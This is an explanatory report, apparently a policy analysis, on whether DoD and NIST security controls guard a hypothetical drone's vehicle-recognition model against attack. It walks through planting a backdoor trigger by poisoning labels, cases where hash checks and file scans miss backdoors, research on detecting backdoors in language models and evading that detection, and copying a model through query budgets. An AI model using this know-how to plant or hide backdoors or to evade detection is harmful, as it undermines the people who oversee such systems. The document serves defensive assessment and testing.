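- **A pretrained model.** The contractor might start from a model that another organization has trained, and inherit its backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless example, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose makers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during its first training. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French.
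- **The drone's own flights.** The enemy could paint white rings on ordinary buses and drive them where the drones fly. The contractor would collect the pictures and correctly label them "bus", and the model might learn to associate the ring with buses. Later the enemy paints rings on trucks.

The last route would probably need more pictures than false labels would, and it might not work at all. But if it worked, every label and every record of where the pictures came from would still be accurate.

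DoD acknowledges in the same entry that poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain. It also expects "due diligence" in buying datasets, followed by monitoring to make sure that developers train the model on the correct data. For the drone, the correct data would be the approved set of 60,000 pictures. If the 300 poisoned pictures were already in that set when it was approved, the monitoring would not flag them, because it checks that the contractor used the approved set.

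### Controls on suppliers and provenance

SR-3 requires a process for finding and correcting weaknesses in the supply chain, and protections that the organization chooses. For the drone, the owner could require background checks on the people who label pictures, or have two companies label the same pictures and compare the results. The comparison would be particularly useful because a dishonest labeller at one company couldn't change the other company's labels. But SR-3 would also let the owner choose just a list of approved vendors.

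The labelling company may well be a subcontractor. NIST's enhancement SR-3(3) requires the main contractor to pass its supply chain obligations down to subcontractors, but it isn't on DoD's lists for AI systems.

SR-4 requires valid provenance for systems, components and "associated data". NIST defines provenance as the history of something's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, and says it may include the people who made the changes. This definition fits training data well. A good record for the drone would show who took each picture, who sold it, who labelled it and whether anyone relabelled it.

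A provenance record makes it harder to add pictures of unknown origin, and it helps investigators if someone later catches a supplier cheating. However, it describes only where a picture came from, and an assessor can check the whole record without opening the picture. A reputable company can deliver poisoned pictures with complete and accurate records if one of its employees is working for the enemy.

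SR-4(3) requires controls to confirm that a component is genuine and unaltered. NIST's examples include digital signatures and monitoring for performance outside the specification, which can indicate tampering. Such monitoring works for a counterfeit chip that overheats, but a model with a backdoor meets its specification until someone shows it the trigger, so the 94% detection rate would count as evidence that the model is genuine.

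### What a matching hash proves

Programs usually meet SI-7, the control on file integrity, with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one of the model's 20 million parameters will almost certainly change the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash isn't practical.

Here is how the hash might work for version 8 of the drone's model:

| Date | What happens | Does the later hash check reveal it? |
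|---|---|---|
| 2 May | A labeller adds the 300 poisoned pictures | No |
| 5 May | The contractor trains version 8 on the server | |
| 6 May | The contractor calculates the hash of the model's file and signs it | |
| 7 May | An intruder replaces the file on the server | Yes, because the hashes differ |
| 8 May | Each aircraft calculates the hash and compares it with the signed one | |

If no intruder changes the file on 7 May, the hashes match and the aircraft loads the model, including the backdoor that the labeller planted on 2 May. The hash check doesn't detect the backdoor because a match proves only that the file hasn't changed since 6 May.

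It would be well worth the contractor hashing the training set earlier, because a hash taken on 1 May would expose the additions made on 2 May. But that hash would still match if the pictures were already poisoned when they reached the contractor. The supplier could hash them before delivery, but its own employees could still poison them before that. However early the first hash is taken, it can't show whether the pictures had already been poisoned.

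NIST's wording also limits SI-7 to "unauthorized changes", and the contractor authorized both the training set and the training run. For ordinary software, SA-10(4) goes further by requiring developers to compare each new version of the code with the previous one. DoD leaves this control off the lists, and it would help little here because all 20 million parameters change every month for legitimate reasons.

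### Controls on changes and code

CM-3 puts changes under formal control, and CM-5 restricts who can make them. DoD marks both as applying to models during development, along with CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve a change. If the drone's owner applies these controls to the training set as well as the software, a dishonest engineer can't add 300 pictures alone.

Whether the second person would notice anything depends on what the reviewer looks at. If the reviewer sees only a note that 2,000 pictures have arrived from the usual supplier, probably not. But checking labels by hand is surprisingly effective. For m poisoned pictures in a set of N, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is roughly:

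1 − (1 − n/N)^m

With 300 poisoned pictures among 60,000, a random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and on average it contains three. The reviewer would have to notice that three trucks labelled "bus" all had white rings on their roofs, among perhaps a dozen accidental labelling mistakes. Checking the sample would take one person a day or two. CM-3(2), which covers testing and validating changes, would be a natural place to require this check. But checking labels can't catch the painted buses, because their labels are right.

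The remaining control in this group, SA-11(1), requires developers to run static analysis, which examines code without running it. DoD says in the guide that algorithms and data need assessment against controls like this one. But NIST describes static analysis as a search for common coding flaws and for libraries that are outdated or have known vulnerabilities. It could find such a flaw in the contractor's training code, but it cannot assess a picture or a list of parameters.

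Static analysis could also miss a tampered training program. A line that changes some labels from "truck" to "bus" as it loads them might look like normal data preparation. A person who knew what the program was supposed to do would be more likely to question that line. SA-11(4) provides for manual code review, but DoD doesn't list that control.

### Bills of materials and file scanners

The idea behind a software bill of materials also applies to a model and its data. A model bill of materials would identify the training data and code and any pretrained model the developers started from. A data bill of materials would list each batch of data with its source, date, labellers and hash. DoD asks for something close to this in the form of documents on the origins and reliability of data, and its glossary defines a "data card" that describes how people collected, processed and protected a dataset.

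Model-file scanners instead look for program instructions that a model file has no good reason to contain, such as one that opens a network connection. Some common model file formats can contain instructions as well as parameters, and a computer may run those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can use them to take over the computer. Scanning fits SI-3, protection against malicious code, which DoD marks for models in use.

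| Tool | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | A library with a known flaw | Anything the model has learned |
| Model bill of materials | The outside model that the contractor started from | A backdoor in that outside model |
| Data bill of materials | Every model version trained on a given supplier's pictures | Which of those pictures are poisoned |
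| Model-file scanner | Instructions that attack the computer when it loads the file | A backdoor in the parameters |

Bills of materials are most useful after someone discovers corrupted data, because without them nobody would know which aircraft to ground. If investigators catch the labelling company's employee in July, a data bill of materials might show that the company supplied 4,000 pictures and that the contractor used them in versions 5 to 8. The army can then withdraw those versions, and the contractor can retrain without the pictures.

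The scanner is easier to misunderstand, because security staff also use the word "backdoor" for hidden code that lets an intruder into a computer. A clean scan is good evidence against that kind of backdoor, but the drone's backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the model's weights. Saving the model in a format that can't contain instructions would make the file safe to load but leave the backdoor intact.

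### Searching the finished model

It is sometimes possible to detect a backdoor in a finished model, though most recent results concern language models. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to make a suspect model repeat memorized pieces of its poisoned training data, then ranks recurring phrases as possible triggers. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the malicious behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On a harder task, with backdoors that made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

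That is a strong result, although 13 clean models are too few to establish the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined this assumption with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) argues more broadly that many detection methods assume narrow kinds of trigger and require repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search.

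Attackers can also adapt to detection methods. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers by examining a model's parameters without running it. The method recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models. It recovered no part of the trigger in any of the 16 models where the attacker had planned around the part of the model it scans. In eight of those models, the attacker hid the trigger using only random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

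Another approach is to detect the trigger when it is used. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared ways of spotting inputs that set off a backdoor in a language model. Each method's score was the probability that it would rate a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a simple trigger that the model had learned well, the methods scored above 0.94. Methods that rely on the model's internal representations had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context. For the drone, this kind of detection would raise an alarm only after the enemy had started using the ring.

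Searching for a trigger may be easier in the drone's model than in a language model, because the drone's model has only three labels. For each pair of labels, a tester can compute the smallest roof pattern that reliably makes the model mistake one for the other. A large enough pattern can fool almost any model, so the tester compares sizes. If it takes a pattern covering a fifth of the roof to make the model label trucks as armoured vehicles, but only a thin ring to make it label them as buses, the contractor should look at the training pictures of buses. A large or faint trigger might not stand out this way, so finding a suspicious pattern is much stronger evidence than finding none.

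### The control that comes closest

NIST's SR-5(2) requires an organization to assess a component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it. NIST lists backdoors among the things to look for and suggests methods including testing with full knowledge of the component. Because the requirement applies to updates, it would cover the drone's new version every month.

SR-5(2) isn't on any of DoD's lists for AI systems. The closest listed control, SR-6(1), calls for testing or analysis of the supply chain, and DoD marks it for the host but not for the model. The drone's owner could add SR-5(2) during tailoring, but would have to explain that "backdoor" includes behaviour the model has learned. Otherwise an assessor could reasonably accept a clean file scan. The security plan might require the contractor to run the pattern search on every version, report the smallest pattern for each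 pair of labels, and have someone inspect the training pictures whenever one pattern is unusually small.

Most of the effort should still go into controlling suppliers and access, because an attacker who can't get bad pictures into the training set can't use them to plant a backdoor, and the search methods can miss one. The existing controls on suppliers and access are fairly strong, but they give the authorizing official evidence only about the people, records and computers that produced version 8. Unless the owner adds a search, nobody will have examined version 8 itself for a backdoor before it goes onto 40 aircraft.

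## Do any controls stop a model from being copied or its training data recovered?

Several controls on DoD's lists make a model harder to copy. They work better against copying than against evasion or poisoning, because a thief needs access to an account, a file or a piece of equipment. But none of the listed controls requires anyone to measure how much an attacker could learn from the model's answers, and most of the protection on the drone program's ground server would not protect a captured aircraft.

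### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can query a model sends it pictures, records the answers and trains a substitute on them:

φ* = argmin over φ of Σ loss( g(xᵢ; φ), f(xᵢ; θ) )

Here g is the substitute and φ its parameters. This is ordinary training, except that the original model's answer, f(xᵢ; θ), replaces the correct label. The attacker doesn't have to label the 10,000 pictures, but the substitute is also trained on the original model's mistakes.

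Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, copied object detectors of four designs. Their attacker sees the position, label and confidence score of each object the detector finds, knows which kinds of object it recognizes, and has many unlabelled pictures of similar scenes. With 10,000 queries, the copies scored over 70% on the team's measure of extraction performance. An enemy could easily meet these conditions for the drone's model, since it can photograph its own trucks from the air.

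To save queries, Li and colleagues send the pictures that the half-trained substitute finds most confusing. Part of the score for each object is:

u = c × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))²

c is the substitute's confidence that there is an object at all, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of its two likeliest labels. With c at 0.9, an object that looks 48% like a truck and 45% like a bus scores 0.85. One that looks 95% like a truck and 3% like a bus scores less than 0.01, so the attacker doesn't waste a query on it.

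An attacker without suitable pictures can generate artificial ones, but needs many more queries. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), a substitute model reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, after about 2 million queries. On a harder set with 100 classes, two newer methods reached more than twice the accuracy of an older one, using 10 million queries instead of 30 million. A query limit that stops current attacks may therefore fail to stop later ones.

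Some attackers try to calculate the parameters instead of imitating the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls these equation-solving attacks. For a very simple model that outputs a probability p from d inputs, each answer gives one linear equation:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

With d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for every weight w and the constant b exactly. Neural networks are much harder to solve this way. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) reports 108,200 queries for one equation-solving attack on a neural network, compared with 300 for one attack that trained a substitute. The drone's model has 20 million unknowns and its equations aren't linear, so an enemy that could only send queries would almost certainly settle for a substitute.

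### Recovering the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a picture and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Models tend to make smaller errors on pictures they trained on, so a simple attack guesses "yes" whenever

loss( f(x; θ), y ) < τ

for some threshold τ. Suppose this flags 60% of the drone's training pictures and 20% of other pictures. If half of the attacker's candidates were really in the training set, a flagged picture has a 75% chance of being one of them. If only 1 in 100 was, the chance is about 3%, and the enemy learns very little from any single picture.

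The enemy would also rarely have the exact picture the Americans used. It could photograph the same depot from a similar angle, but the signal would probably be weaker. So the enemy might get some hints about which of its sites the army had photographed, but would have difficulty compiling a reliable list.

Model inversion starts from the label. The attacker searches for a picture that the model rates as strongly as possible as, say, an armoured vehicle:

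x* = argmax over x of [ score of "armoured vehicle" in f(x; θ) − λ · R(x) ]

R(x) penalizes pictures that look like noise, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Inversion reveals the most when a label has only a few similar training examples, as in a face recognition model with one label per person. Each of the drone's labels covers thousands of vehicles, so inversion would probably produce a blurry composite from which the enemy would learn nothing new. The risk would be more serious if the army added a label for one secret type of vehicle.

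### What the lists include

The controls most relevant to copying appear on DoD's development and deployment lists as follows:

| Control | Development list | Deployment list |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Host and model | Host and model |
| AC-6, least privilege | Host and model | Host and model |
| AC-10, concurrent session control | Host and model | Not listed |
| AC-23, data mining protection | Host only | Not listed |
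| AU family, audit | 21 entries | No entries |
| SC-5, denial-of-service protection | Model only | Host and model |
| SC-28, protection of information at rest | Host and model | Host only, but its encryption enhancement, SC-28(1), is marked for the model |
| SI-20, tainting | Model only | Model only |

The gaps in the last column are odd, because people query a model once it is in use, and DoD names extraction, inversion and membership inference among the threats at that stage. The drone's ordinary baseline may still require the missing controls, and a military system that kept no logs at all would be very unusual. But a team that relied only on the deployment list to protect its model from copying would miss those controls.

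AC-3 and AC-6 are the main controls against outright theft. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, points out that thieves can read a model's parameters from a live system or take them from where engineers build it, such as a data scientist's version-control system. In the drone program, these two controls would have to cover the ground server, the contractor's engineers and any backup of version 7. Both are easy to test, but they can't distinguish an analyst who sends 300 pictures on a busy day from one who sends 300 to train a copy of the model.

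AC-23 is the best match for copying by query. NIST suggests limiting the number and frequency of queries, limiting the types of response, and alerting staff to unusual queries. However, NIST wrote the control for databases, and its examples of data to protect are database records and fields. The owner chooses which "data storage objects" the control covers and could name the model, since its parameters hold information about 60,000 pictures. An assessor wouldn't expect the control to cover the model unless the security plan said so.

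Limiting the types of response could mean hiding the confidence scores. This removes detail that helps an attacker, especially with membership inference, but the attacker can still train a substitute model on the labels alone. Researchers have worked on copying models that return only labels.

A log of who logged in and when would not reveal that an enemy had taken over an analyst's account. To detect that, the program would need to record every query and look for patterns across accounts, such as the submission of pictures that no American drone took. DoD lists AC-2(12), monitoring accounts for atypical use, for deployed models, which partly meets this need. AU-13 is less helpful than it sounds, because NIST describes it as monitoring outside sites, such as social media, for information that has already escaped, and an enemy laboratory is unlikely to post its copy of the model there.

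SC-5 may slow copying, though its purpose is to keep a service running. The program would therefore set the request limit by what the server can handle, and a server that can handle ten pictures a second can return 864,000 answers in a day.

SI-20 helps reveal a theft but doesn't prevent one. Open Security Architecture's *SI-20 Tainting* reproduces the control, which requires the owner to embed "data or capabilities" that show whether someone has removed information, such as false email names. The equivalent for a model is a watermark. The contractor could train the drone's model to label a few secret, meaningless pictures "bus", and later check whether a suspect model does the same. This might work against a dishonest supplier, but the US Army can't send test pictures to a model inside an enemy laboratory. A watermark is also technically a small backdoor, so the contractor would have to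 make sure the enemy could never disguise a truck as a bus by painting a secret picture on it.

### A query budget for the ground server

Suppose the army lets analysts submit still pictures to the drone's model through a page on the ground server, and an enemy gets hold of some of their accounts. The time needed to copy the model is:

T = Q / (r × k)

Q is the number of queries the attack needs, r is the daily limit per account and k is the number of accounts. The two studies above give plausible values of Q for an attacker with suitable pictures and one without, although neither study attacked a model quite like the drone's:

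| Limit on each account | Accounts | Queries per day | Time for 10,000 queries | Time for 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1 | 864,000 | 17 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1 per second | 1 | 86,400 | 2.8 hours | 23 days |
| 500 per day | 1 | 500 | 20 days | 11 years |
| 500 per day | 20 | 10,000 | 1 day | 200 days |

A limit of one query per second hardly delays an attacker who has pictures of trucks. A daily limit helps much more, but it has to be high enough for analysts to do their work, and a patient attacker can stay just below it. AC-10 wouldn't change any row of the table, because it limits how many sessions an account can have open at once, and this attacker needs only one per account.

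The table also shows how long staff have to catch an attack in the logs. If the program retrains the model every month, a 20-day attack on version 7 can finish before version 8 replaces it. Staff have almost three weeks to notice a single account that uses its full allowance every day, but only one day if the attacker spreads the work across 20 accounts.

### Capturing the aircraft

None of these limits stops an enemy who has one of the 40 aircraft from copying the model. At four bytes per parameter, the model's file is about 80 megabytes, and an engineer who can read the drone's storage can copy it in seconds without querying the model.

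Encryption under SC-28 makes the parameters hard to recover while the power is off, but the onboard computer has to decrypt them before using them. If the drone starts without anyone entering a key, the key is stored in the aircraft, and a good laboratory may find it. The program could instead load the key before each flight and keep it only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. That would help if the crash cut the power, but not if the enemy recovered the drone with its computer still running.

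An enemy who can't read the file can still feed pictures to the running computer. The model has to label every frame of live video, so it can't have a strict query limit. At 25 frames per second, it would answer 10,000 queries in less than seven minutes and 2 million in about 22 hours. The account controls and server logs wouldn't help, because the queries would never reach the server.

DoD deals with captured equipment mainly through a separate anti-tamper policy. DoD's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), Directive 5200.47E, defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information, broadly the technology that gives US forces an advantage. One stated purpose is to impede the development of countermeasures, which would include netting computed from a stolen model. DoD's *What Is Anti Tamper* divides the methods into deterring, impeding, detecting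 and responding. For the drone, a sealed case could impede an engineer, a sensor could detect it being opened, and the computer could respond by erasing the key.

DoD requires anti-tamper measures only "when warranted", based on the consequences of a compromise and how exposed the system will be. The Tailoring Guide recommends an intelligence assessment of whether an AI system gives US forces a technical advantage, and the directive applies if it does. A program might decide that a cheap drone with a vehicle finder doesn't qualify. Basing that decision only on the aircraft's price would be a mistake, because one captured drone exposes the model on the other 39.

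GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, reported in 2008 that program managers had trouble identifying critical technologies and deciding how much anti-tamper protection was enough. DoD issued the current directive in 2015, partly to assign responsibilities.

Unlike the lists of controls, the directive requires DoD organizations to evaluate anti-tamper measures independently of the program that built them, so someone outside the drone program should check whether the protection works. But the anti-tamper plan is part of the Program Protection Plan, an acquisition document that isn't in the authorization package, so the authorizing official may have to ask for the results of that check. The closest control, SR-9 on tamper resistance, is on DoD's list for design and acquisition but not on its list for deployment.

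Protection that eventually fails is still useful if it delays extraction. If an enemy laboratory needs ten weeks to extract version 7, the army will be flying version 9 or 10 by then.

### What the thief gains

A stolen copy mainly helps the enemy with evasion. The enemy can try thousands of netting patterns on the copy and print only the best one, and nobody on the American side sees the failed attempts.

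Retraining reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Version 8 of the drone's model shares 60,000 of its 62,000 training pictures with version 7, so the two may well make similar mistakes. After losing an aircraft, the army should assume that the enemy has that version of the model, design netting that fools it, and test whether the same netting fools the current version. Nothing on DoD's lists requires this, but they do include incident handling (IR-4), and the owner could write the test into the response plan.

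### Measuring what the answers give away

An assessor can confirm that only 30 people can query the drone's model, that each is limited to 500 queries a day, and that the stored file is encrypted. These checks don't determine what someone could do with 500 answers. The answers might be nearly worthless or enough to build a useful copy, depending on the model and on what it returns with each label.

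For training data, there is at least a mathematical way to limit the leak. NIST mentions differential privacy in its discussion of AC-23. In this technique, the contractor adds carefully chosen noise during training so that no single picture affects the result very much. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any membership inference attack:

P(flagged, if in the training set) ≤ e^b × P(flagged, if not in the training set)

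A smaller b gives more privacy but usually reduces accuracy. With b = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of other pictures can correctly flag at most 2.7% of the training pictures. With b = 5, the limit is 148%, which is no guarantee. An official who reads only that the program "uses differential privacy" therefore needs to ask for the value of b. The guarantee covers individual training pictures and doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model.

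To measure how easily someone could copy it, a tester has to try. Suppose a team gets ordinary access to the ground server's page, trains a substitute, computes netting against the substitute, and tries that netting on the real model:

| What the tester could get | Copy agrees with the model | Vehicles the real model misses under the netting |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters themselves | 100% | 70% |
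| 10,000 answers with confidence scores | 85% | 50% |
| 10,000 answers without scores | 82% | 47% |
| 500 answers without scores | 55% | 20% |

These figures are invented, but an official could use real ones in this form to judge how much each protection helps. Here, hiding the scores makes little difference, while limiting an attacker to 500 answers brings the miss rate close to the 15% that random netting caused in the earlier example. The first row is the one to use for an aircraft that might be shot down.

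An owner could require this test by filling in the blanks in CA-8 or SA-11(2), as with evasion testing. Without the test, the program will have to guess at its query limit.

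## Who does test the model against attack, and does the result reach the official who signs?

DoD uses test and evaluation (T&E), a separate process from authorization, to find out whether a system works. T&E testers have firmer instructions to attack a model than cybersecurity assessors do, but the firmest apply to live fire testing, which many systems never undergo. The clearest orders to send results to the authorizing official cover cybersecurity tests, and people can reasonably disagree about whether attacking a model with patterned netting counts as a cybersecurity test.

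### Developmental, operational and live fire tests

Developmental testing finds problems while engineers can still fix them cheaply. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished system under realistic conditions. Live fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. The name comes from shooting at vehicles, but the testing now includes cyberattack and electronic attack.

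The binding rules for the last two are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems that took effect in December 2024. For developmental testing, DoD published its guidebook on AI-enabled systems two months later, and that is guidance. Between them, they mention attacks on the model or its data in these main places:

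| Document | What testers are to do | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Include poisoning, evasion, "interrogation" and extraction in live fire tests | "Must" |
| Manual | Plan for conditions, such as malicious data poisoning, that could push the system outside its expected limits | "Must" |
| Manual | Evaluate the model's performance, for example its robustness against adversarial inputs | "Will involve" |
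| Manual | Track the model's security and performance during adversarial attacks | "May include" |
| Guidebook | Use red teams to find worst-case failures | Advice |
| Guidebook | Search for inputs that make the model fail | "May be useful" |
| Guidebook | Check that training and test data are free from poisoning | Advice on carrying out a binding policy |
| Guidebook | Identify any vulnerability to adversarial inputs | Advice on carrying out a binding policy |

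The first row is the nearest thing in DoD's public rules to a required attack test. If the drone had to undergo live fire testing, the army could hardly satisfy that row without trying to fool the model. But the manual sets no pass mark and doesn't specify how much the attacker should know about the model.

The Department of Defense manual also defines one of the attacks, extraction, badly. Its glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques", which is an ordinary use of AI and not the theft of a model. The glossary's definition of "interrogation", querying an AI system to obtain information, is closer to copying a model through its answers. A sensible test team would understand the intended meaning, but a program office that wanted to avoid the test could cite the glossary.

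The bigger limitation is that not every system has to undergo live fire testing. Federal law requires it for major systems with features that protect their users in combat, and for major munitions and missile programs. A new tank with a target-recognition model would need it. The surveillance drone carries nobody and probably costs too little to be a major system, so the army may never have to give it a live fire test.

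The remaining possibility is operational testing, where the manual's wording is weaker. Robustness against adversarial inputs appears in a list of examples, after accuracy, precision (the share of the model's detections that are right) and recall (the share of real vehicles it finds). A team could report those three and leave out robustness. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature, so it would not cover a headquarters chatbot.

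### Fresh test data and the hidden trigger

The Department of Defense requires testers to hold back an independent dataset that the developer never sees and that shares no examples with the developer's data. This helps a little against poisoning. The department's definition of poisoning also includes tampering with test data, which could hide a bad model from testers.

For the drone, independent testers would collect and label their own pictures instead of setting aside some of the contractor's 60,000. Their labels would be right even if the contractor's supplier had planted wrong ones. But the test would expose the white-ring backdoor only if some of the trucks in the testers' pictures had white rings on their roofs.

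The independent dataset must allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs" and include examples unlike the training data. Testers could meet this requirement by adding trucks under netting, but they could also meet it with fog, a dirty lens and an unfamiliar model of truck.

### Looking for the worst case

Testers usually can't try every condition, so they try some and estimate the rest. Suppose the drone's model finds 96% of vehicles from 60 metres and 92% from 120 metres. A tester would expect about 94% from 90 metres, which is a fair estimate if performance changes smoothly with height.

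A learned model's output doesn't always change smoothly as conditions change. DoD warns in its guidebook that standard test designs therefore tend to make these models look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour. Netting with a design computed to fool the model doesn't fall between any two conditions on the test plan, so testers can't estimate its effect from the results under those conditions.

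DoD advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. If m(c) is the share of vehicles that the model misses under condition c, then over n conditions:

average = (1/n) × Σ m(cᵢ)

worst case = max over i of m(cᵢ)

Suppose the team tests 100 conditions, and the model misses 6% of vehicles in 99 of them and 70% in the one with computed netting. The average miss rate is 6.6%, and an official who sees only that figure would have no reason to worry.

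DoD suggests finding the worst case through search-based adversarial testing, in which each result guides the choice of the next test. A tester might try 20 netting patterns, keep the four that hide the most trucks, make five variations of each and repeat. Ten rounds would cover 200 patterns, which is too many to print and film, so the search has to run in simulation. DoD says all the tools it knows of for automating such searches assume an accredited simulation is already available.

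A suitable simulation may be hard to get. A simulation that DoD has already approved for ordinary software needs further testing before anyone uses it with a learned model, because learned models can react to details that people and ordinary software ignore. For example, if the simulated trucks have slightly wrong shadows, the search for attack patterns may find one that works only on trucks with wrong shadows. The team would still have to print the best few patterns and fly the drone over them.

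Mathematical proof would be better than searching for attacks, because it can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. In some cases, analysts can use formal methods to calculate a bound on a model's worst error. DoD acknowledges that applying these methods to machine learning is still largely a research area. The bound also covers only the kinds of change that the analyst can describe mathematically, and it is difficult to describe every possible fold and angle of a net over a truck.

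Some programs may instead add a monitor that checks whether the model is still reliable. The drone's monitor could remove the labels and alert the operator to watch the video whenever the picture is unlike anything in the training data. DoD calls this runtime assurance and warns that it complicates testing. The testers would have to check that the monitor detects the netting, that it doesn't remove the labels too often, and that an enemy can't design netting that defeats both the model and the monitor.

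### Will the testers get the model?

An enemy with a captured drone may have the model's parameters, so the army's testers need them too. The Department of Defense recognizes this in the manual, which requires program managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organizations are to help shape contracts so that the government can get the trained parameters. The test team must also include AI experts, although someone who is expert at building models may have no experience attacking them.

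The contract may limit how well the testers can attack the model. DoD warns in the guidebook that the usual contract language on "software" may not cover a machine learning model, and that language on "data" may not cover the pictures used to train and test it. If the army signed such a contract, the contractor might refuse to hand over the parameters of version 7 or charge extra for them. The testers could still attack the model through queries, but they would learn little from this about what an enemy with a captured aircraft could do.

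### Other people who may have to approve the model

DoD already requires people to verify, validate and accredit the models and simulations that support its decisions. In the guidebook, DoD applies that policy to learned models and their data. Roughly, verification means checking whether the model was built correctly, validation means checking whether it suits the mission, and accreditation is an official's approval of the model for a particular use.

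DoD says this work includes searching for poisoned data and for any vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which it says might arrive through a cyberattack or "environmental manipulation". The guidebook's glossary mentions camouflage that confuses an image-recognition model but not people, which describes the netting exactly.

A model that needs no ATO of its own may still need an accreditation, and the official who grants it should have evidence about evasion. Each service chooses its own accrediting authorities. Unless the army picks the same person to grant both the accreditation and the ATO, one official could accept the evidence about netting and the other might never read it. Someone also has to judge whether each month's retrained model needs validating again, and DoD recognizes that frequent retraining makes this judgment a burden.

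Autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated, go through a further review under Directive 3000.09. The drone in this example only labels vehicles, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. It would become one if the army armed it and let it choose and strike vehicles by itself.

Senior officials review such a weapon twice. Before formal development, they check that there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". Before the weapon reaches the troops, they check that the testing was adequate and complete. The program must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, which would help if an enemy found a pattern that fooled the model.

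DoD writes in the guidebook that these reviews must account for adversarial vulnerabilities when assessing the risk of unintended engagements, which suggests that "adversarial action" covers more than radio jamming. For an armed drone, that includes the risk that netting or paint makes a school bus look like an armoured vehicle. The reviewers would probably ask about this before approving the weapon.

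DoD's guidebook ties the reviews to autonomous weapons, but one passage overstates their reach by calling them mandatory for all AI-enabled programs. The narrower reading better fits the directive, which is titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Most military models, including those that sort maintenance records or label video for a person, won't get these reviews.

### Who checks the testers?

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is independent of the services that buy the weapons, keeps a list of programs under oversight. It covers mainly the largest acquisition programs, plus others the director selects. Under the Department of Defense manual, programs on the list must submit their test plans for review and approval, and only the director can approve exceptions.

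A program that isn't on the list still has to follow the manual, but the service's own test agency applies it without the director's approval. A program with 40 small drones would probably not be on the list. If the army's testers decided that accuracy, precision and recall were enough, the director's office would be unlikely to object.

The office has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. The services' test agencies conduct most of the tests, and the order didn't remove those testers. But it left fewer people to notice when a test plan lacks an attack test.

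Reading such a plan also takes unusual knowledge. A reviewer has to recognize that "robustness testing" with blurred pictures doesn't test the model against an intelligent enemy, and that an attack using version 7's parameters is much harder to withstand than one using random patterns. A small office may have only a few people who can judge this, and they will have other programs to review.

### DARPA's attack programs and the department's own tools

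The technology for attack tests exists, partly because DoD paid for it. DARPA, the department's agency for advanced research, ran a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) from about 2019 to 2024. Its researchers worked on the theory of why models are vulnerable and on defences that would work against many kinds of attack. They also built tools to test whether a defence worked.

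GARD's best-known products are Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks against a model and its defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM started and GARD extended. Another product, APRICOT, is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in everyday places. A developer can use it to test a detector without printing any patches, but needs patterns computed for the drone's own model to learn how well an enemy who had that model could attack it.

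As GARD ended, DARPA passed GARD's work to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office. That office develops test software under its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program, whose documentation DoD mentions in the guidebook. One of the program's packages, HEART, adapts the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for people who test image models for the department. The drone's contractor could use such software to attack each month's version digitally before loading it onto an aircraft.

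Digital attacks still can't replace field tests. DARPA announced a later program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in 2025 to close that gap. SABER aims to build an AI red team, to serve as an example for others, that would attack ground and air systems likely to enter service soon. The team is meant to combine physical attacks, such as adversarial patches, with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the machine learning model itself.

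A real enemy will combine methods of attack. It might steal a drone's model through the ground server, use the copy to design camouflage netting that fools the model, and jam the radio link so that the operator gets only a few frames in which to notice the mistake. If a cyber team tests the server and a separate team tests the model, each could report a tolerable risk and miss what an enemy could do by exploiting both weaknesses together.

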